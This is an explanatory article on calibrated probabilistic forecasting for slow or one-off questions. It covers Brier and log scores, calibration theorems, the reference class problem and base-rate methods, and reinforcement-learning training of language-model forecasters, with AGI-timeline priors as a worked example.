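# Training calibrated judgment on questions that rarely resolve or never repeat

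## Forecasting questions, probabilities and scores

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, usually as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists, economists and epidemiologists routinely issue such forecasts, and the US intelligence community has funded large experiments on how to improve them. More recently, researchers have begun to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to forecast political and economic events. They compare a model's stated probabilities with what happened and adjust the model accordingly. For some of the most important questions, such as whether two particular states will go to war or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, this feedback comes decades late or concerns an event with no close parallel. Whether an AI system can still learn to give trustworthy probabilities for these questions is a problem in statistics and psychology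 as much as in machine learning.

### Late feedback and the lack of repeats

A forecasting question needs exact wording, because vague words make the forecast unclear. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. The question must also state what counts as a yes and by when. Its resolution is the moment when those criteria settle the answer, and its horizon is the time between forecast and resolution.

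A forecaster might be asked whether it will rain in Seattle tomorrow, whether a named government and a named rebel group will agree to a ceasefire within six months, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, say one that kills a tenth of humanity.

The rain question resolves in a day, and the weather record holds thousands of similar days. The ceasefire question also resolves fairly soon, but it is a one-off question, with no identical cases from which to calculate a frequency. As Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) write in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, "History only unfolds once". An analyst of the Syrian civil war cannot observe thousands of Syrian civil wars. At best, the analyst can use earlier civil wars, which are rarer and more varied than psychiatric patients with the same diagnosis. Even the outcome can stay in dispute. Mellers and colleagues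 note that in 2023 analysts were still arguing over whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities.

The catastrophe question is both one-off and slow, meaning that its answer takes years or decades to arrive. A question can also be slow without being one-off. It takes fifty years to find out whether a healthy forty-year-old will live to ninety, yet insurers can price the risk easily because millions of people have already lived through those ages.

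Feedback on long-range forecasts can take decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report on forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders that they collected in 1988 and 1997. They could not score the full set of 25-year forecasts until 2022, and a few of the 1997 questions, on nuclear war, run until 2097. They also conceded that some of their criteria failed the clairvoyance test, because even a person who could see the future would have had to ask what "formally declared nuclear power" meant. Vague criteria are a particular problem for slow questions, since whoever wrote the question may no longer be around to explain them.

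### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with how often such events happen: of all the events given 70%, about 70% occur. Discrimination is a different skill, that of giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that do not. (Many statisticians call it "resolution", a word used here only for the settling of a question.)

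Forecasts can discriminate between outcomes and still be badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts that had this problem. When the forecaster gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time; when the forecaster gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the high probabilities overstated the chance of rain.

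Both definitions apply to large sets of forecasts. No single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was calibrated, and philosophers disagree about whether a single event has a true probability.

### Two scores and why honesty pays

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

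The main alternative is the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus the log score. The choice matters most near 0% and 100%, as these values show (with natural logarithms):

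| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.99% hardly changes the Brier penalty if the forecast is wrong, but it doubles the log penalty, and a wrong forecast of 100% has an infinite log penalty. The same holds for low probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% for a catastrophe get almost the same Brier score whether or not it happens, but the hundredfold difference between them could decide whether a government spends money on prevention.

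Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, stating whatever the scoring formula favoured rather than what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

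q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, honestly reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Some plausible alternatives lack this property. If the Brier score used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate. Counting right and wrong calls doesn't reward exaggeration, but it doesn't discourage it either. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains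 that such a count depends only on which side of 50% the forecast lies, so forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same score.

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but comparisons of scores can still be unfair. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of questions, since everyone scores better on easy ones. Scores may also use different scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used here. Tests with several answer options often sum the errors in the same way, which gives an even guess among four options a score of 0.75.

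### What a Brier score is made of

A single average conceals whether a forecaster lacks calibration or discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort N forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and the event happened in a fraction fₖ of them. Let b be the base rate, here the fraction of all N cases in which the event happened. Then

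Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty, where

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Uncertainty is a property of the questions, not the forecaster, and is largest when the event happens half the time. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that strictly proper scores in general can be decomposed in this way.

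Brier's paper includes ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Here are four invented forecasters facing ten such days. The last two rate the same five days as risky, and all three wet days are among them.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 20% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 60% on the risky days, 0% on the others | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
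| 90% on the risky days, 10% on the others | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The forecaster who always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell anyone which days will be wet. The overconfident forecaster in the last row is much less well calibrated but far more useful. Brier's real forecaster scored 0.095 on this scale, better than any forecaster in the table. Base-rate forecasts also do not depend on the horizon, as Gneiting and Raftery note. This matters for slow questions because somebody who knows the right base rate can stay calibrated 25 years ahead with no foresight about particular cases.

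For this reason, a low calibration error is weak evidence of forecasting skill by itself. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives an example from image classification. Other researchers had recommended correcting miscalibration by replacing all the probabilities within a band with the frequency observed in that band. On one standard set of images, this cut miscalibration to about a seventh, but the overall Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified images rose from 4.9% to 11%, because the correction had merged probabilities whose differences were informative. Resin got better results with a smoother correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order, so calibration can be improved without this loss of accuracy.

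The split also needs a lot of data. If a forecaster uses each probability only once, every group holds one event, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and even an ideal forecaster looks miscalibrated. Analysts avoid this by pooling nearby probabilities or fitting a smooth curve, but both methods still need many resolved questions, which don't yet exist for forecasts about 2100.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

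Forecasting tournaments produce many resolved questions. The organisers publish questions with fixed resolution criteria, participants give probabilities and revise them as news arrives, and the organisers score everyone after the questions resolve. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete on hundreds of questions. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, the questions typically resolved within 12 months. Most were one-off questions that resolved quickly, like the ceasefire question.

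The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers, trained them in probabilistic reasoning and combined their forecasts by algorithm. It also ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. Some experts whom the project consulted had expected it to fall back towards the average, because they thought the superforecasters had mostly been lucky.

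That persistence is encouraging for one-off questions. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* links overconfidence to the frequency and type of feedback people get. But weather forecasters get both quick feedback and many repeats, so we can't tell from their record which of the two they need. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had few close repeats, and the 2014 article by Tetlock and colleagues puts their overconfidence at about the same low level as that of weather forecasters. Prompt feedback on many different one-off events may therefore be enough, although selection, training and teamwork also helped. The tournaments provide much less evidence about slow questions. The organisers chose superforecasters by their results over months, and skill at that range may not carry over to decades.

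### How a language model forecasts and learns

A language model gives a forecast by writing a probability as part of its text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task formally as using the information available at time t to report the probability that a question will resolve "yes" at a later time τ. In the simplest case, the model answers from what it learned in training, which includes nothing after a date called its knowledge cutoff. More elaborate systems, called agents, gather evidence first. The agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can search a news archive, read whole articles and run calculations, for instance to estimate a base rate. On the ceasefire question, an agent might look up the latest talks, count how often similar talks succeeded, weigh the differences and answer 35%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang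 and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible error into two parts: the agent may miss evidence it could have found, or it may draw the wrong probability from the evidence it has.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and the training program adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this loop for tasks where software can check the answer. For forecasting, the reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed. Suppose a model answers the same question four times, with 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of about 0.16. A common method reinforces the answers that beat the average, here 70% and, most strongly, 90%. If 70%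 was the best estimate the evidence allowed, this pushes the model toward overconfidence. But about three in ten events that deserve 70% fail to happen, and each failure pushes the model's estimates back down. The model therefore learns calibration from the combined effect of many outcomes, and the training program can't compute this reward until the questions resolve.

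## What calibration can mean for an event that happens once

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that two particular states will go to war next year. By itself, this forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because the frequency of a single event can only be 0 or 1. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call the intuitive definition of calibration "meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated".

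However, only the forecast has to repeat, not the event. Forecasts of a war, a bankruptcy and a volcanic eruption can all belong to one set of 3% forecasts, which is calibrated if about 3% of the events happen. Dawid stressed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that calibration, unlike the frequency definition of probability, does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. Forecasting tournaments can therefore measure calibration on one-off questions. But the war forecast belongs to several sets, such as all the forecaster's 3% forecasts, those about wars, and those with a horizon of a year. The forecaster may be calibrated on one set but not another, and the record alone doesn't show which set matters for these two states.

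### Three readings of a 3% chance

A frequentist defines an event's probability as how often such events happen in a reference class, the set of comparable cases used to calculate a base rate. The two states belong to many classes, such as all pairs of states, perhaps pairs of neighbours, and perhaps pairs of nuclear-armed neighbours with a disputed border. The frequency of war may differ in each. The cases in a narrower class are more like the one being forecast, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only that case. Strict frequentists conclude that a single event has no probability.

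On the propensity reading, a probability is a tendency of the situation, much as fragility is a property of a glass, so a situation that occurs once can have a probability of its own. But it is hard to say which features of the situation count. Two states with a disputed border may have a weak tendency to go to war, and that tendency may be stronger if their armies have mobilised. If every fact about the world at the time counts, the situation will never recur and nobody can measure its tendency.

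On the subjective reading, 3% is a person's degree of belief. Dawid describes the usual definition in terms of bets: someone who believes 3% regards 3 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if war breaks out. The main requirement is coherence, which means never accepting a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. The ordinary laws of probability follow from this requirement, but it doesn't determine the number, so a coherent person can believe 3%, 0.01% or 60%.

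Philosophers call the choice among comparable cases the reference class problem, and they have usually treated it as an objection to frequentism. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability face a dilemma over it. Subjectivists can require reasonable people to match their beliefs to the relevant frequency, but then somebody has to choose that frequency. Without this requirement, it is unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number. The same dilemma applies to propensities, and which side applies depends on whether they belong to a type of situation or to one unrepeatable situation. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that war has one probability given one description of the two states and another given a fuller description. There is then no single true number to find, but somebody must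 still decide which conditional probability to act on.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief does not help, because the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain those beliefs. Two careful forecasters can therefore look at the same evidence, choose different reference classes and answer 1% and 5%, and the outcome will not show which of them reasoned better. Dawid avoids this problem by treating a forecast as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 0 or 1, rather than of some underlying true probability, and by judging the forecaster on the whole series.

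### Coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved a theorem about what a coherent Bayesian must believe about their own forecasts in such a series. A coherent Bayesian holds degrees of belief and updates them on new evidence by the laws of probability. In the theorem, this forecaster predicts rain one day at a time and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose we test the forecasts on a set of days, such as those with forecasts near 30%, all Mondays, or the days that follow rain. If we choose each day using only what the forecaster knew when making that day's forecast, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days in the set will approach the average forecast for those days as the set grows.

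Before each outcome, the forecaster expects the error (the outcome minus the stated probability) to be zero on average, since otherwise they would have stated a different probability. Past errors don't change this, because the forecaster has already taken them into account. The errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game, and their average tends to zero whichever rounds we choose in advance to count.

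Dawid thought the result damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. By the forecaster's own beliefs, whether each temperature exceeds its median is an independent toss of a fair coin, so the chance that 80 or more of the next 100 do is less than one in a billion. If it happens anyway, a sensible person concludes that their medians are too low and raises them. A coherent forecaster cannot do this, because their medians already allowed for everything they knew, including their past errors. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own beliefs as tentatively as a statistical model, and admitted that this is incoherent.

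Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the article, replied that coherence is a very mild demand. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. The theorem describes a forecaster's belief about their own calibration, not their track record. Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that, in a topological sense, any forecasting system is miscalibrated on most of the sequences it might meet, even though a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. An AI system's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated, even if it reasons consistently.

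The theorem doesn't support even the belief for slow questions, because it requires each outcome to arrive before the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, examined forecasters who get no such feedback. If these forecasters regard a set of events as interchangeable, they expect to be calibrated on it only if they also regard the events as independent. For example, a forecaster might give 3% to each of 100 disasters by 2100 because all of them depend on one cause that has a 3% chance of arising. These forecasts are coherent, but the forecaster expects either no disasters or all 100, never the three that calibration would require.

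### Calibration without knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster could be sure of becoming calibrated on any sequence of events. They framed the problem as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the events. Oakes (1985) had already shown that for every fixed forecasting rule, some sequence of events leaves the forecaster miscalibrated. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, every low forecast precedes rain and every high forecast precedes a dry day. Foster and Vohra proved that if the forecaster may pick each forecast partly at random, so that Nature cannot know it in advance, the stated probabilities come as close as desired to the observed frequencies, no matter what happens.

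Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. Suppose a forecaster who may use only multiples of 10% has said 30% on ten days, five of them rainy, and 40% on ten other days, three of them rainy. That is two rainy days too many at 30% (five instead of three) and one too few at 40% (three instead of four). The forecaster now says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3, so that the two past errors balance (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1). Only the record for whichever forecast was given changes. Rain makes the record worse if the forecast was 30% and better if it was 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. On average the total error hardly changes either way, while the number of days keeps growing, so the error per day falls to a low level that depends on how finely spaced the permitted forecasts are.

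This method uses no information about the weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it repairs the past record without predicting anything, and they note that it works for any series of yes/no events, related or not. A forecaster who knew nothing about politics could use it on questions about wars and elections. Foster and Hart suggest that this makes superforecasters' good calibration less mysterious, though they don't believe superforecasters consciously use such a method.

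Passing a calibration test therefore does not prove knowledge. The method does, however, need a long, steady supply of outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that the guaranteed error of such randomised strategies shrinks in general only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Questions about 2100 have no outcomes yet, so nobody can manipulate the record on them in this way or check a forecaster's calibration on them.

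### Stricter tests

An obvious reply is to test calibration within subgroups. In a 2011 article, Foster and Vohra consider a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain, in a place where the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. They are not calibrated on days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. An examiner could add many such checks. For political forecasts, the examiner could test questions about wars separately from questions about elections, or long horizons separately from short ones.

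Subgroup checks expose lazy forecasters, but in principle an ignorant forecaster can still pass them. Foster and Vohra report a proof that, for any countable list of checks, including every check a computer could run, some randomising method eventually passes them all. They also describe a broader theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. It shows that if a test gives a verdict after finitely many outcomes and would very probably pass someone who stated the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about the events can pass it with the same high probability.

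These theorems show what is possible, but the forecasters in them may need unrealistic abilities. Foster and Vohra cite a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. Comparing forecasters also helps. If one of several forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test that checks each forecaster's calibration given what the others said can tell them apart. If none of them knows, they may all pass.

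Using subgroups also may not settle the probability for an individual case. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) explains that several predictors can match the overall pattern of outcomes equally well and still give the same individual different probabilities. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce such disagreement when a system makes many predictions, but cannot settle the right reference class for one case. Settling it would require checking every possible way of dividing the data, which no finite sample allows. These methods can therefore help a forecaster with thousands of resolved questions narrow the range of defensible answers on similar questions, but they offer little help with a war that has no close parallels.

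The other reply is to require discrimination as well. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score. This score also depends on discrimination, so no trick can reduce it to zero on every sequence. They also prove that miscalibration is the easier part to repair. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the forecaster can replace the next 70% with 40% and keep updating the correction as outcomes arrive. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by as much as the original forecasts lost through miscalibration, whatever the outcomes are. But the correction again depends on outcomes, so a forecaster cannot use it to repair poor calibration on questions that resolve slowly.

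Calibration is still useful for making decisions. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts that are calibrated in the ordinary sense are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the log score. They show that, over a long series, someone who acts as if calibrated forecasts were true probabilities would have gained almost nothing by responding to each stated probability with a different action. This holds whether a traveller takes an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain or waits until 99%. But the guarantee is about averages over many decisions, so it does not cover a government's one-time decision about whether to prepare for a catastrophe.

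### How many questions a test needs

All of these tests need many questions when the events are rare. Suppose that an event happens 1% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. On a single question, the second forecaster's score is worse by 0.0008 if the event does not happen and better by 0.0392 if it does. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times the expected gap the examiner wants to detect.

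Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.004/√n. The expected gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when √n is about 20, so the examiner needs about 400 questions. More generally, if one forecaster states the true rate q and the other states p, the number is

n ≈ 16q(1 − q)/(p − q)².

| True rate, stated by one forecaster | Other forecast | Expected gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
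|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.04 | 36 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.000004 | about 4,000 |

Even 400 questions are often too few. The expected number of events is then four, and if there are more than eight, which happens about 2% of the time, the wrong forecaster scores better. The observed gap reaches two standard errors in only about 60% of such tests, and raising that to 80% takes about 800 questions. The log score requires more questions, about 580 instead of 400 by the same calculation. Seeing no events in 50 questions is weak evidence, since the chance of that is 61% if the true rate is 1% and 22% if it is 3%.

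The same noise affects a model in training, so Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, asks how far forecasting counts as a task with verifiable answers.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and real questions often share causes. A single financial crisis can settle dozens of questions about banks, currencies and governments in the same direction. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n questions carry only as much information about the average as

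n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 400 questions and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 80. With a correlation of 0.05 it is 19. Writing more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.01 the limit is 100, so the examiner would never get the equivalent of 400 independent questions.

Correlation reduces the effective number of questions less when it is confined to separate topics. If the 400 questions fall into 40 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, they are equivalent to about 73 independent questions, and adding new topics would raise that number without limit. New topics therefore help more than additional questions on the same topics. Questions about AI catastrophe lack this variety. Many of them depend on the same few developments in technology and politics, so they would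 tend to resolve together.

### From short questions to long ones

Nobody can collect 400 resolved forecasts about the year 2100, so researchers test a forecaster on questions that resolve soon and then decide how far to trust it on long-range ones. The short-range record supports that trust only if the same skill produces both kinds of forecast. The theorems of Dawid and of Foster and Vohra don't support this transfer assumption, because they concern forecasts with regular feedback and place no limit on how a forecaster behaves once the feedback stops.

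Small errors on short-term questions can also grow into large errors over longer periods. Suppose a country has a constant 1% chance of civil war in each half-year. Over 25 years, or 50 half-years, the chance of at least one civil war is about 40%. A forecaster who thinks the half-yearly chance is 3% will put the 25-year chance at 78%, about 38 percentage points too high. Yet on the half-yearly questions, this forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than that of a forecaster who correctly says 1%, a difference that takes hundreds of independent questions to detect. In reality the half-yearly chance would change over time, and forecasters could disagree about that too.

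Short-range and long-range forecasting may also require different skills. To forecast whether a ceasefire will hold for another month, it helps to follow the news closely and to remember that most things stay as they are. Over 25 years, today's news and the status quo are less useful guides, and base rates and an understanding of slow trends matter more. A forecaster who is good with base rates may therefore lose discrimination at long horizons but stay calibrated, unless the event has no precedent and it is unclear which base rate to use.

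Some statisticians and philosophers have doubted that a calibration record bears on a single event. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers someone who uses an expert's probability to judge one event, and suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the person taking the advice. Track records are still useful. Someone choosing between two advisers on a possible war has good reason to prefer the one whose forecasts on earlier wars were more accurate. But that reason depends on a judgment, which the score does not provide, that the new case resembles the old ones in whatever made the adviser accurate.

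Cases can stop being similar even within a single organisation. Foster and Hart's 2021 article describes a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so its purchasing team had learned to buy more than was forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated system replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team dropped the habit. Foster and Hart warn that a correction that works at one time may be wrong at another. Xu and colleagues list calibration under distribution shift, meaning on data unlike those a system has learned from, among the things AI forecasters still need.

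The transfer assumption is partly testable. Researchers can compare a forecaster's calibration and discrimination at horizons from a week to several years, and the few long-range human forecasts that have already resolved extend the comparison to decades. A steep decline in performance between a week and a year is a strong reason to distrust the same forecaster at 25 years. Stable performance over that range is weaker evidence that the forecaster can be trusted at 25 years, because the causes that matter over decades may have little effect within a year.

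## Building a reference class for an event without precedent

To forecast an event that has never happened, a forecaster can count cases of something similar and then correct for the differences. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means starting from the details of the case and imagining how events might unfold. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo illustrated the difference in 1993 with a team, Kahneman's own, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made their estimates, one of them, an expert on curricula, thought back over similar teams and realised that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

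### From a count to a probability

To use the outside view, a forecaster chooses comparable cases, counts how many had the outcome, and converts that count into a yearly rate and then into a probability for the forecast period. The forecaster then adjusts the probability for whatever is special about the case at hand.

The nuclear proliferation questions that Tetlock and colleagues posed in 1988 and 1997 can serve as an example. Each time, they asked how likely each of 21 suspects, nearly all of them states, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. Within 25 years, five of the 42 cases had done so, or 12%. If the yearly chance f stays constant, the chance that nothing happens in T years is (1 − f)ᵀ, so the chance of at least one event is

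P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

With P = 12% and T = 25, f is about 0.5% a year. The same formula gives about 5% over ten years and 22% over fifty.

People often make mistakes when converting a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war means a 63.4% chance over a century, but Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who add up the yearly figures and get 100%, and others who in effect average them and stay at 1%. Studies have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

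The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average yearly chance is 1%, but the chance over a century is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the event can never happen. The forecaster should convert each candidate rate into a probability for the whole horizon before averaging.

The final adjustment is easier to make in odds. Suppose a suspect state expels its nuclear inspectors, and such expulsions are three times as common among states that go on to test a weapon as among those that don't. Multiplying the odds of 5 to 37 by three gives 15 to 37, a probability of 29%. The forecaster should not count the same fact twice, though. If a state is in the class because it has a weapons programme, the programme is no reason to raise its probability again.

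### How the class drives the answer

The 12% depends on which states Tetlock and colleagues regarded as suspects. They chose states that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or plausibly had the capacity to build a weapon. They point out that adding extremely improbable nuclear powers, such as Iceland and Fiji, would easily shrink the base rate. If they had included all of the world's roughly 190 states in both years, the rate would have been 5 in 380, or 1.3%. If they had included only the five states they name as examples of ongoing programmes (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya), it would have been 40%, because each was a suspect in both years and four of those ten cases ended in a declared weapon.

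All three frequencies are correct, but they imply different probabilities for a single state. For Iran in 1997, an estimate of 1.3% would have left out the most relevant thing forecasters knew, while an estimate of 40% would have been based on very few cases.

The researchers also looked for topics where 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so that the questions would be neither too easy nor too hard. A base rate taken from a set of forecasting questions therefore partly reflects what the question writers found worth asking. This matters for an AI system that learns from such sets, because the questions people ask about wars don't cover a random sample of pairs of states.

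### Few events or none

Narrow classes often contain few events or none. Among the states that Tetlock and colleagues name as having abandoned a weapons programme, none of ten cases ended in a test, but a forecast of 0% would be absurd. The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After s events in n cases, it puts the chance of an event in the next case at

(s + 1)/(n + 2),

as if the forecaster had seen two additional "virtual" cases, one with the event and one without. For none in ten this gives 8%. The rule starts from a probability of 50% before any data arrive, which is far too high for most rare events.

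Partial pooling uses a better starting point, the average of a wider class. The forecaster represents the unknown rate in each group by a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1, which works like a stock of virtual cases. If the wider class has base rate b and the stock contains m virtual cases, the estimate for a group with s events in n cases is

(mb + s)/(m + n).

The estimate for a group with few cases stays near the average, while the estimate for a large group stays close to that group's own rate. Here are the 42 proliferation cases, sorted using the examples Tetlock and colleagues give, with b = 12% and m = 10. The sorting is rough. For example, South Africa had not yet given up its weapons in 1988.

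| Suspects | Events | Raw rate | Laplace's rule | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing programme | 4 of 10 | 40% | 42% | 26% |
| Abandoned programme | 0 of 10 | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| All others | 1 of 22 | 5% | 8% | 7% |

The estimate for ongoing programmes depends heavily on the number of virtual cases. It is 35% with two instead of ten, and 17% with fifty. Statisticians can estimate this number from the data, choosing a small one if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, but three groups are too few to do this well. The counts also exaggerate the evidence, because the four events in the first row come from two countries, Pakistan and North Korea, which each appear twice.

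### A technology with no past cases

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied similar tools to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson sought a reasonable probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020, but who knew nothing about how close researchers were.

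AI research began in 1956 and by 2020 had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure from 1956 drops to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

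Davidson's solution is to keep one virtual success but add many more virtual failures. If the chance in the first year was 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next T years is

T/(N + n + T − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. For AGI by 2036, the formula gives a probability of 16/(N + 79), so the forecast depends on N. Davidson used four reference classes to estimate it.

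| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | Relevance, according to Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | about 1/300 (from 1/3000 to 1/50) | 4.2% (from 0.5% to 12%) | highest |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | moderate |
| Other transformative technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% | weak in practice |
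| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | lowest |

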